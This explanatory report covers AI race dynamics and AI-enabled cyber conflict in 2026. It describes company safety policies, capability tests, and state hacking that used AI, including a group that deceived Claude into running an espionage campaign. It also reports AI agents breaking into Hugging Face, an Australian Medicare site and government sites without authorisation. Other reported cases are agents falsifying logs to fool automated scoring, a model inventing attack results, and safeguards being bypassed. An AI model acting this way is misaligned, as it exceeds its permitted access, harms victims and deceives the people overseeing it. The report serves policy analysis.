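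The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are less convincing than their mathematics. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its progress on long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a state will speed up if it believes it is losing, but the number of missiles does not show whether the Americans took fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out spying, voluntary disclosure and agreements, and they treat decisiveness as fixed and known to both sides.

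In another model, a longer lead can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that if the state that is behind is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderate, it will hold back from using a risky technology until it catches up. When enmity is high, a wider gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary. By widening the lead, American chip controls would make AI safer in the first case, but in the second they could push China to gamble on risky AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, agree with Armstrong and colleagues that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are nearly level.

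### What companies did in 2026

The clearest sign of competitive pressure came from Anthropic, which had marketed itself on safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the precautions for the next level in place before reaching it.

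Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

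Anthropic's explanation does not settle what caused the change, because a company that wanted looser rules for other reasons could also blame its rivals. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an account that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers oversimplified but not wrong. He reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that an earlier description of such policies did not explicitly promise that a company would pause even if its rivals carried on, but thinks it would be odd to read in an exception for that case.

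OpenAI's conduct later in the year suggests that competition does not always make developers accept more danger. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

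These decisions show that competition does not always override caution. But they came after accidents, which the theoretical models leave out. In those models a disaster harms everyone equally, whereas a smaller accident harms the company responsible most, through lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A company can have good commercial reasons to stop after an accident and still take large risks with a danger it has not yet seen. A two-week delay is also short compared with the leading AI models' lead of several months on cyber tasks, though some of OpenAI's American rivals were probably much closer than that. Shelving a release and pausing a broad range of work sacrifice more than a two-week delay, so they are better evidence of restraint.

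On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes its three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, while Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model of its own.

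The replies fit the model better than they might seem to. In the worked example, both teams would gain if both were completely safe, but either would lose out by being completely safe alone. Competitors in that position would probably ask for a joint slowdown and, on their own, do only what barely slows them down. On this reading, Amodei's essay and Anthropic's February policy are consistent, since both treat pausing as something that rivals must do together.

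### From companies to states

In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." Rendall and colleagues, who quote this statement, also note that his administration cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason to oppose regulation. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a comfortable gap can take more precautions, but Trump treated America's lead as something that safety rules would put at risk. He may think that the gap is small or that defeat would be terrible, or he may not believe the danger is large.

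Companies also compete under different conditions from states. A company that falls behind loses money and perhaps its independence, but the law still protects it. A state may fear losing its sovereignty, which makes its enmity higher in the model's sense. Governments can also require every company to take the same precautions, so that none loses by being careful, but no authority can do this for governments. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that the American or Chinese government would pause in the same position. The pauses still matter to a race between states as long as private companies build the systems. An American company that pauses slows the American effort whatever the president wants, though Chinese companies might not do the same.

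The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for how a state behaves. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller and his fellow scientists were still worried at the time of the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States accepted the risk because it feared a German bomb, and would have been more careful if its competitor had been Britain. But Germany surrendered two months before the test, and they cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was clear. Competition with Germany may have started the project, but the project no longer needed a German rival to continue.

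## How has AI changed cyberattacks between states?

A state with a lead in AI could use it as a weapon soonest in cyberspace, because cyberattacks don't require factories. States already break into each other's computer networks to spy, and sometimes to disrupt them. AI makes this faster and cheaper, and can now do some of the work that used to require experts.

### The stages of an attack

A cyber operation usually has four stages. The attackers find a weakness, such as a programming error or a stolen password. They use it to get into a network, and then spread from the first computer they control to the ones they want. Finally, they steal information or disrupt whatever the network runs. Each stage can take skilled people hours to weeks, and even a large state has a limited number of people with these skills.

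At first AI helped mainly with deception. In July 2025 Microsoft counted more than 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content online, over twice as many as a year before, according to AP's *Microsoft: Russia, China Increasingly Using AI to Escalate Cyberattacks on the US* (2025). AI also replaced clumsy English with fluent English in emails meant to trick people into giving up passwords.

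AI agents, which act through software tools over many steps with little supervision, can now link the stages of an attack. Early in 2026 Microsoft wrote that attackers were experimenting with such agents, but that it had not seen them used at scale. In July someone published ARTEX, a free tool meant for testing a network's defences. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps to reach it (Help Net Security, *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework*, 2026). By November Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups, as well as criminals, using ARTEX.

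One of these groups, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state, tried to log in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that most of these attempts failed, but in several successful cases the group gained administrator privileges less than three hours after choosing a target. Microsoft says ARTEX AI uses only familiar techniques, so its advantages are speed and scale.

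AI has done less to help attackers hide. By default ARTEX does nothing to conceal its activity, and its bursts of rapid requests stand out in a network's records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though later ones may be quieter. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. Weak concealment is a bigger problem for spies, who may want to stay in a network for years, than for attackers who want to shut it down immediately.

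### Who is using it?

Anthropic published the first detailed account of a state using AI to run an attack, which was carried out with its own Claude models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. It then used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

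Anthropic said that only a few of the campaign's break-ins succeeded. It also found that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work. Security researchers outside the company complained that it had not published the technical traces they would need to check its account, so the attribution to China rests largely on Anthropic's word. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures how much of the work Claude did, but the people who chose the targets may have done the most important part.

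Microsoft's reports a year later make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, but they do not confirm it. They describe other groups and come from a company with a different view of the attacks. ConnectWise, a software company that Storm-0940 apparently broke into, also said the evidence pointed to a China-aligned group.

The attackers behind the October and November 2026 attacks on Western governments are harder to identify. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and had to shut down several applications. In late November, Canada found a breach in the system it uses to issue export permits, and an attack forced parts of Britain's welfare department offline. Canada did not name the attackers or link them to the other two cases, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese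 and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports that unidentified attackers who apparently used ARTEX stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA. Thousands of copies of ARTEX are in circulation, so finding its traces in a network does little to identify who sent it.

### How capable the models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models from different companies the same tests, so its results are easier to compare than the companies' own claims. In one set of separate tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

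In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months, or roughly tripling each year. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

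The exact rate is uncertain. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure the limit of its abilities. AISI also restricts how much text a model can process on each task, which understates what the newest models can do. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model from before Mythos is left out.

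AISI also builds simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in its first test, compared with 16 for the next best model. Another network, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts inside the network, there are no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

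Zero Energy, the newest network, is harder. AISI spent five months building it, with realistic protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but announced on 1 December that two had solved it.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed |
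|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

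Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British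 company networks unaided. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

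Irregular was more cautious. It judged that Astra could endanger real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, so both findings can be right. AISI's December result supports OpenAI's rating more than Irregular's caution, since Zero Energy had strong protections and the models received only a goal. Neither company's finding shows what Astra could do against active human defenders.

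### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. Attackers have long had the advantage in cyberspace, because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all. AI adds to this advantage by making attacks cheap to attempt. At $168 a run, a state could attempt 10,000 networks like Zero Energy for about $1.7 million. Without AI, it would need thousands of skilled people, who are much harder to find than the money.

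Defenders can use the same models, and they can start before attackers do. A software maker that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it for every customer at once, and then no attacker can use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing therefore gives trusted organisations early access to Mythos. Mythos had found thousands of software flaws by the time Anthropic announced it in April, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). If software owners fix such flaws before attackers have a comparable model, AI could make the world's software safer.

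This works only if people install the repairs. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which can put systems without the repair in more danger. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. However, OpenAI suspected that Astra might have been trained on some of the material, and built a newer test. The NCSC now tells organisations to repair flaws within hours instead of days.

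A large software company might manage that, but a water utility probably can't. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders* reports that many banks still depend on complex, decades-old systems. Some old machines cannot accept new software, and the NCSC advises their owners to disconnect them, but a hospital or power company may have no replacement ready.

AI will probably help defenders in some places and attackers in others. A country with the best models but a lot of old, connected infrastructure could be very good at attacking and still be easy to attack. The United States may be such a country. AP calls it the top target for cyberattacks, and many of its organisations have outdated defences. A lead in AI would protect it only as fast as its utilities, hospitals and local governments could repair their systems.

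Governments also have reasons both to fix software flaws and to leave them open. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, which protects its own country, or keep it secret and use it to spy on others. If a rival uses the same software, fixing the flaw protects the rival as well. The defenders' advantage depends on governments and companies choosing to fix flaws, and secrecy makes it hard to know how often they do.

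### Why early access matters

A state that gets a powerful model before its rival does can use it to find flaws to repair in its own systems and flaws to exploit in the rival's. This advantage may not last long. In July, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models about as capable as Astra during 2027. But a spy who gets into a network during a lead of a few months may still be there years later.

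Anthropic chose who would get this advantage when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 200 organisations, including the US government. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI also got early access, which let Britain check for itself how large the advance was. OpenAI later took a similar approach with Astra and planned to give a small group of testers first access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

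In June Anthropic released two stronger models. Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer restrictions, for members of Glasswing. On 12 June, days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic then switched off the models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

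The government was apparently worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this did not justify withdrawing a model with hundreds of millions of users. The general worry was reasonable, because AISI took only six hours to develop a way past all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The suspension was short, and a personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says that access returned in July with the government involved.

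The order also covered citizens of allied countries. A foreign bank that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight, and its government would have learned that Washington can withdraw a model without warning. That gives even friendly states a reason to develop their own models.

China cannot see whether American agencies are using a model like Mythos to repair American networks or to prepare attacks on Chinese ones, because the search for flaws looks much the same in both cases. The model is closer to Jervis's example of Britain's navy, which protected Britain but could also threaten other states, than to his example of bars on a window, which only protect. Chinese officials who assume the agencies are preparing attacks have reason to speed up their own AI work or try to steal the model's weights. American officials could then see either step as proof that they were right to restrict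 access.

### Intrusions in power, water and telecoms

Some intruders enter a network in peacetime so they can disrupt it later. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that it had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The targets made little sense for ordinary espionage, so the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. China denies this.

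Canada's cyber agency reported similar preparations in the country's infrastructure in 2024. It thought adversaries very likely saw civilian infrastructure as a legitimate target for sabotage during a military conflict, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Government Data Stolen By Chinese Hackers*.

The purpose of an intrusion can be hard to judge. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least eight American telecoms companies and intercepted the calls and texts of people in government and politics. That was espionage, but an intruder who controls enough of a telephone network to listen to calls might also be able to cut them off.

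AI could make such intrusions easier to plant and more common. Salt Typhoon is on Microsoft's list of groups that use ARTEX. Mythos Preview's success in Cooling Tower shows that a model can attack a simulated industrial system from start to finish. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Italy and Switzerland warned in November 2026 of autonomous AI attacks on organisations in their critical infrastructure.

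If the United States tightened its chip controls again and an American power company found what appeared to be Chinese code in its network that same week, officials in Washington would have to decide whether the code was there to spy, to warn them off or to begin an attack. The code might be years old and have nothing to do with chips. It might even come from a third country, or from an AI agent that no government had sent. If intruders can gain control of a system in three hours, officials may feel they have no time to investigate.

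China would also be under pressure. Once the Americans found one intrusion, they would look for others, perhaps with AI, and China would have a reason to use its access before losing what had taken years to build. If an attack cut off power, many people with no connection to AI would suffer, and an American president would face demands to retaliate. The same power and telephone lines may also serve military bases, including those with nuclear weapons. A dispute over chips could therefore become a military crisis that neither government wanted.

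The United States answered Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon with public warnings, repairs and sanctions, and neither led to war, which gives some reason for calm. Hidden access to a rival's power grid might even discourage escalation by making the rival more careful, but only if the rival knows about the access, and then it can start to remove it. The United States also did not believe it was about to fall permanently behind when it discovered these intrusions. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage within months might be much less patient.

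## Could one country's AI agents start a crisis by accident?

The Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon intrusions were deliberate. In 2026, AI agents also got into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter, usually while companies were training or testing the agents. The governments the agents reached were those of the United States and its allies. A similar accident between the United States and China could be more dangerous, because each already suspects the other of preparing attacks.

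### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the most serious case, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that it knew AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was the attacker only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

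OpenAI could have known earlier, because one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs like this.

The Australian government waited much longer to hear about its own case. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It opened non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened:

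- 19 June: the agent breaks in.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails a government inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: government staff notice the email.
- 15 September: they confirm that the website has a flaw.
- Nine days after the email: the news reaches the Prime Minister's office.
- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public.

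The email came 83 days after the break-in, which Australia had not detected itself. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*), and his government ordered a forensic investigation and a rapid review. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report AI incidents within a fixed time (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Companies can currently choose whether to disclose them.

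Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The diplomatic effects lasted longer, and in late November Foreign Minister Penny Wong named AI as one of the main challenges for Australian foreign policy, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

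On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites over the summer. In one case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere online. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, also found a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) dates one attempt on a government site to May, about four months before the public heard of it. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) also describes failed attempts on Canadian government websites.

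The United States responded much more mildly than Australia. Both agencies said they had found no harm, and President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026).

Other companies had accidents during tests. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations between April and July, and that one of Google's Gemini models entered those of three companies in May. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, about three months after the first. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

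Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also acknowledged incidents involving the specialist testers AISI and Irregular, and described those incidents as separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

### Ordered, tolerated or unintended?

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its networks has to work out who sent it and whether anyone meant it to be there. A rival state may have ordered the intrusion. A company may have known that its agents were escaping and carried on anyway, perhaps with its government's knowledge. Or the intrusion may have been an accident.

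Even identifying the agent can be hard. Transluce found suspicious activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments, but could not clearly link some of what it found to OpenAI. In October about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, a research company, tried to get private data from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. Epoch AI noticed them, set up a way for them to contact its staff, and received 487 messages in three hours. Yet it could not independently confirm Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*.

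Knowing which model was used in an attack does not reveal who directed it either. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that studies malicious software, found that a version of DeepSeek's Flash model was attacking a European telecoms company and 13 affiliated firms, and had gained access to millions of patient records. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni* reports that an unknown person was directing the model in Chinese. That person might work for the Chinese government, but the use of a Chinese model and the Chinese language is weak evidence of that.

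An agent's behaviour can also give a false impression of its purpose. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify logs, as a spy might to avoid getting caught. But AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that studied the attack, found that the agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scoring rather than people. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

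METR and Redwood could examine the agents' transcripts because OpenAI invited them to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. A Chinese company would probably be much less willing to show such transcripts to American investigators, because the records could reveal what its models can do and where its security is weak. An American company would have the same reason to refuse Chinese investigators.

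The warnings that OpenAI missed show how hard it can be to tell an accident from a risk that was knowingly tolerated. A friendly government might blame the missed warnings on poor communication inside a large company, while a hostile one might conclude that OpenAI had knowingly taken the risk and that Washington had accepted it by refusing to restrain its companies.

A state that did order an attack could also pretend that an AI agent had acted alone. If the victim believed such excuses too easily, its rival could attack again with little risk of retaliation, but if it never believed them, it could punish a government for an attack that government knew nothing about.

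Officials may have to decide what to say long before they have the evidence. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, separate failures disrupted Microsoft's email, banks, Apple's payment service and an internal network of the National Security Agency. The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026) reports that one of the failures stopped all departures from American airports for more than four hours. Many people suspected an attack. On 18 November Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98% confident" that no adversary was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *'Malicious' activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*. Senator Chuck Schumer found the timing too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge Mullin's conclusion, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). A week later, some experts found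 the official explanation plausible but incomplete, according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.

Asianet Newsable's *Trump Admin Rules Out Cyberattack in Recent Technology Outage Series* quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, explaining why he was confident that the outages were not a state-sponsored attack. His agencies know the signs of such an attack and had found none. This method is less reliable for an unintended attack by an AI agent. The agent might leave no familiar signs or happen to use the same techniques as a state's hackers.

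### A hypothetical case: the hospital

Suppose a Chinese company is testing AI agents. Some of them get onto the internet and enter the network of a hospital group in Ohio, looking for data that would help them finish their task. The case would be much the same with an American company and a Chinese hospital.

The crisis is easiest to prevent at this stage. The company could notice and stop the agents, and China could warn the United States through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September. Paul Triolo told VOA in October that a likely trigger for such a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. But the company might not notice in time. OpenAI took eight days to notice suspicious activity after the attack on Hugging Face began, and almost eight weeks to record the Medicare break-in.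 Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

On Saturday the hospital network stops working. Staff in Ohio lose access to patient records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. The agents might not have meant to damage the network. In early July, OpenAI's agents disabled one of the company's own internal services just by using it too heavily. If the hospital suspects an ordinary fault and restores its systems quickly, the public may never hear of the agents. But if a patient dies, there will be pressure to find someone to blame.

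Kyle Chan expects the two governments to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. One of his examples is a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its network by accident. Under that threshold, China would not have to warn the United States until Saturday, whereas Triolo's trigger would require a warning on Friday, when there was still time to protect the hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would also produce many more warnings, most of them about minor incidents.

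By Sunday, American investigators have traced the attack to servers used by the Chinese company and found that someone or something has altered the logs. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The investigators cannot yet tell which kind of incident this is. If officials say only that they are investigating, they can accept either answer later, whereas they will find it harder to back down if they publicly accuse China.

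Washington asks Beijing for an explanation on Sunday night. Chinese officials don't know about the test, because the company has not reported it, and they deny any Chinese involvement. On Tuesday the company finds its agents' records and tells the officials what happened, so their honest mistake now looks like a lie. They could have avoided this by promising to investigate instead of issuing a denial. The same could happen to an American government, since information can move slowly even within one state. OpenAI openly admitted the break-in in its email to Australia, but the email still took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

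If China admits the accident and helps restore the hospital, the crisis could end with an apology and compensation. But China might refuse to hand over records that reveal what its best model can do. Triolo said that whether an incident channel lasts would depend on the protections for sensitive information. Without the records, American officials might break into the company's servers to make sure that the agents had stopped. China would then have to decide whether to retaliate for a deliberate attack by the American government on one of its leading AI companies.

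The agents could also spread from the hospital to other networks. Sisson said both countries' leaders should hear quickly of any incident that reached the systems controlling nuclear weapons or equally vital infrastructure. Leaders can order restraint, but they can also order a military response.

### How likely is such a crisis?

No known incident of this kind has led to a clash between rival powers. The hospital case also assumes more damage than any 2026 incident is known to have caused. But the known cases did not test how rivals would behave. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to think that Washington had ordered the Medicare break-in. Nearly all the evidence comes from American companies. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents or disclosed fewer.

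States have long tolerated harmful cyber intrusions without going to war. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several earlier attacks on Australian companies, including one that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. The United States blamed the Chinese state for Salt Typhoon but did not go to war over it, and it would have less reason to fight over an intrusion that might be an accident. Once a hospital has disconnected the affected computers, its government can usually wait for better evidence without putting its armed forces at a disadvantage. During the November outages, American officials did not blame a foreign state, despite the grounded flights and the suspicions in Congress.

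Governments may be less patient if they believe they are in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that policymakers are especially likely to miscalculate when they must decide quickly based on huge amounts of AI-generated data. They add that the superpowers spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war but have nothing comparable for AI more advanced than humans.

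Accidents may also become more common. One website has counted dozens of unintended AI cyberattacks in 2026, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. Most of these incidents may be minor, and officials who have dealt with several may be slower to assume the next one was deliberate.

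## Can the leading state keep its lead from being stolen?

A state that breaks into a rival's networks may want to copy an AI system rather than damage anything. If it succeeds, it can skip years of research, and the leading state may not know it has lost its lead.

### What there is to steal

The weights are the most valuable single thing to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights could run such a model for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work that out from the weights. Many safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, as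 *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns.

A stolen model gives the thief one set of abilities, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Methods are also easier to steal. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but an employee could give away an important idea in a phone call or at a party. Staff also know which ideas failed, and that knowledge could save a rival months of experiments.

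Chip designs probably take longest to exploit, because the thief still needs a factory that can make the chips.

A state can try to get these things in several ways, and only some of them can yield the full model.

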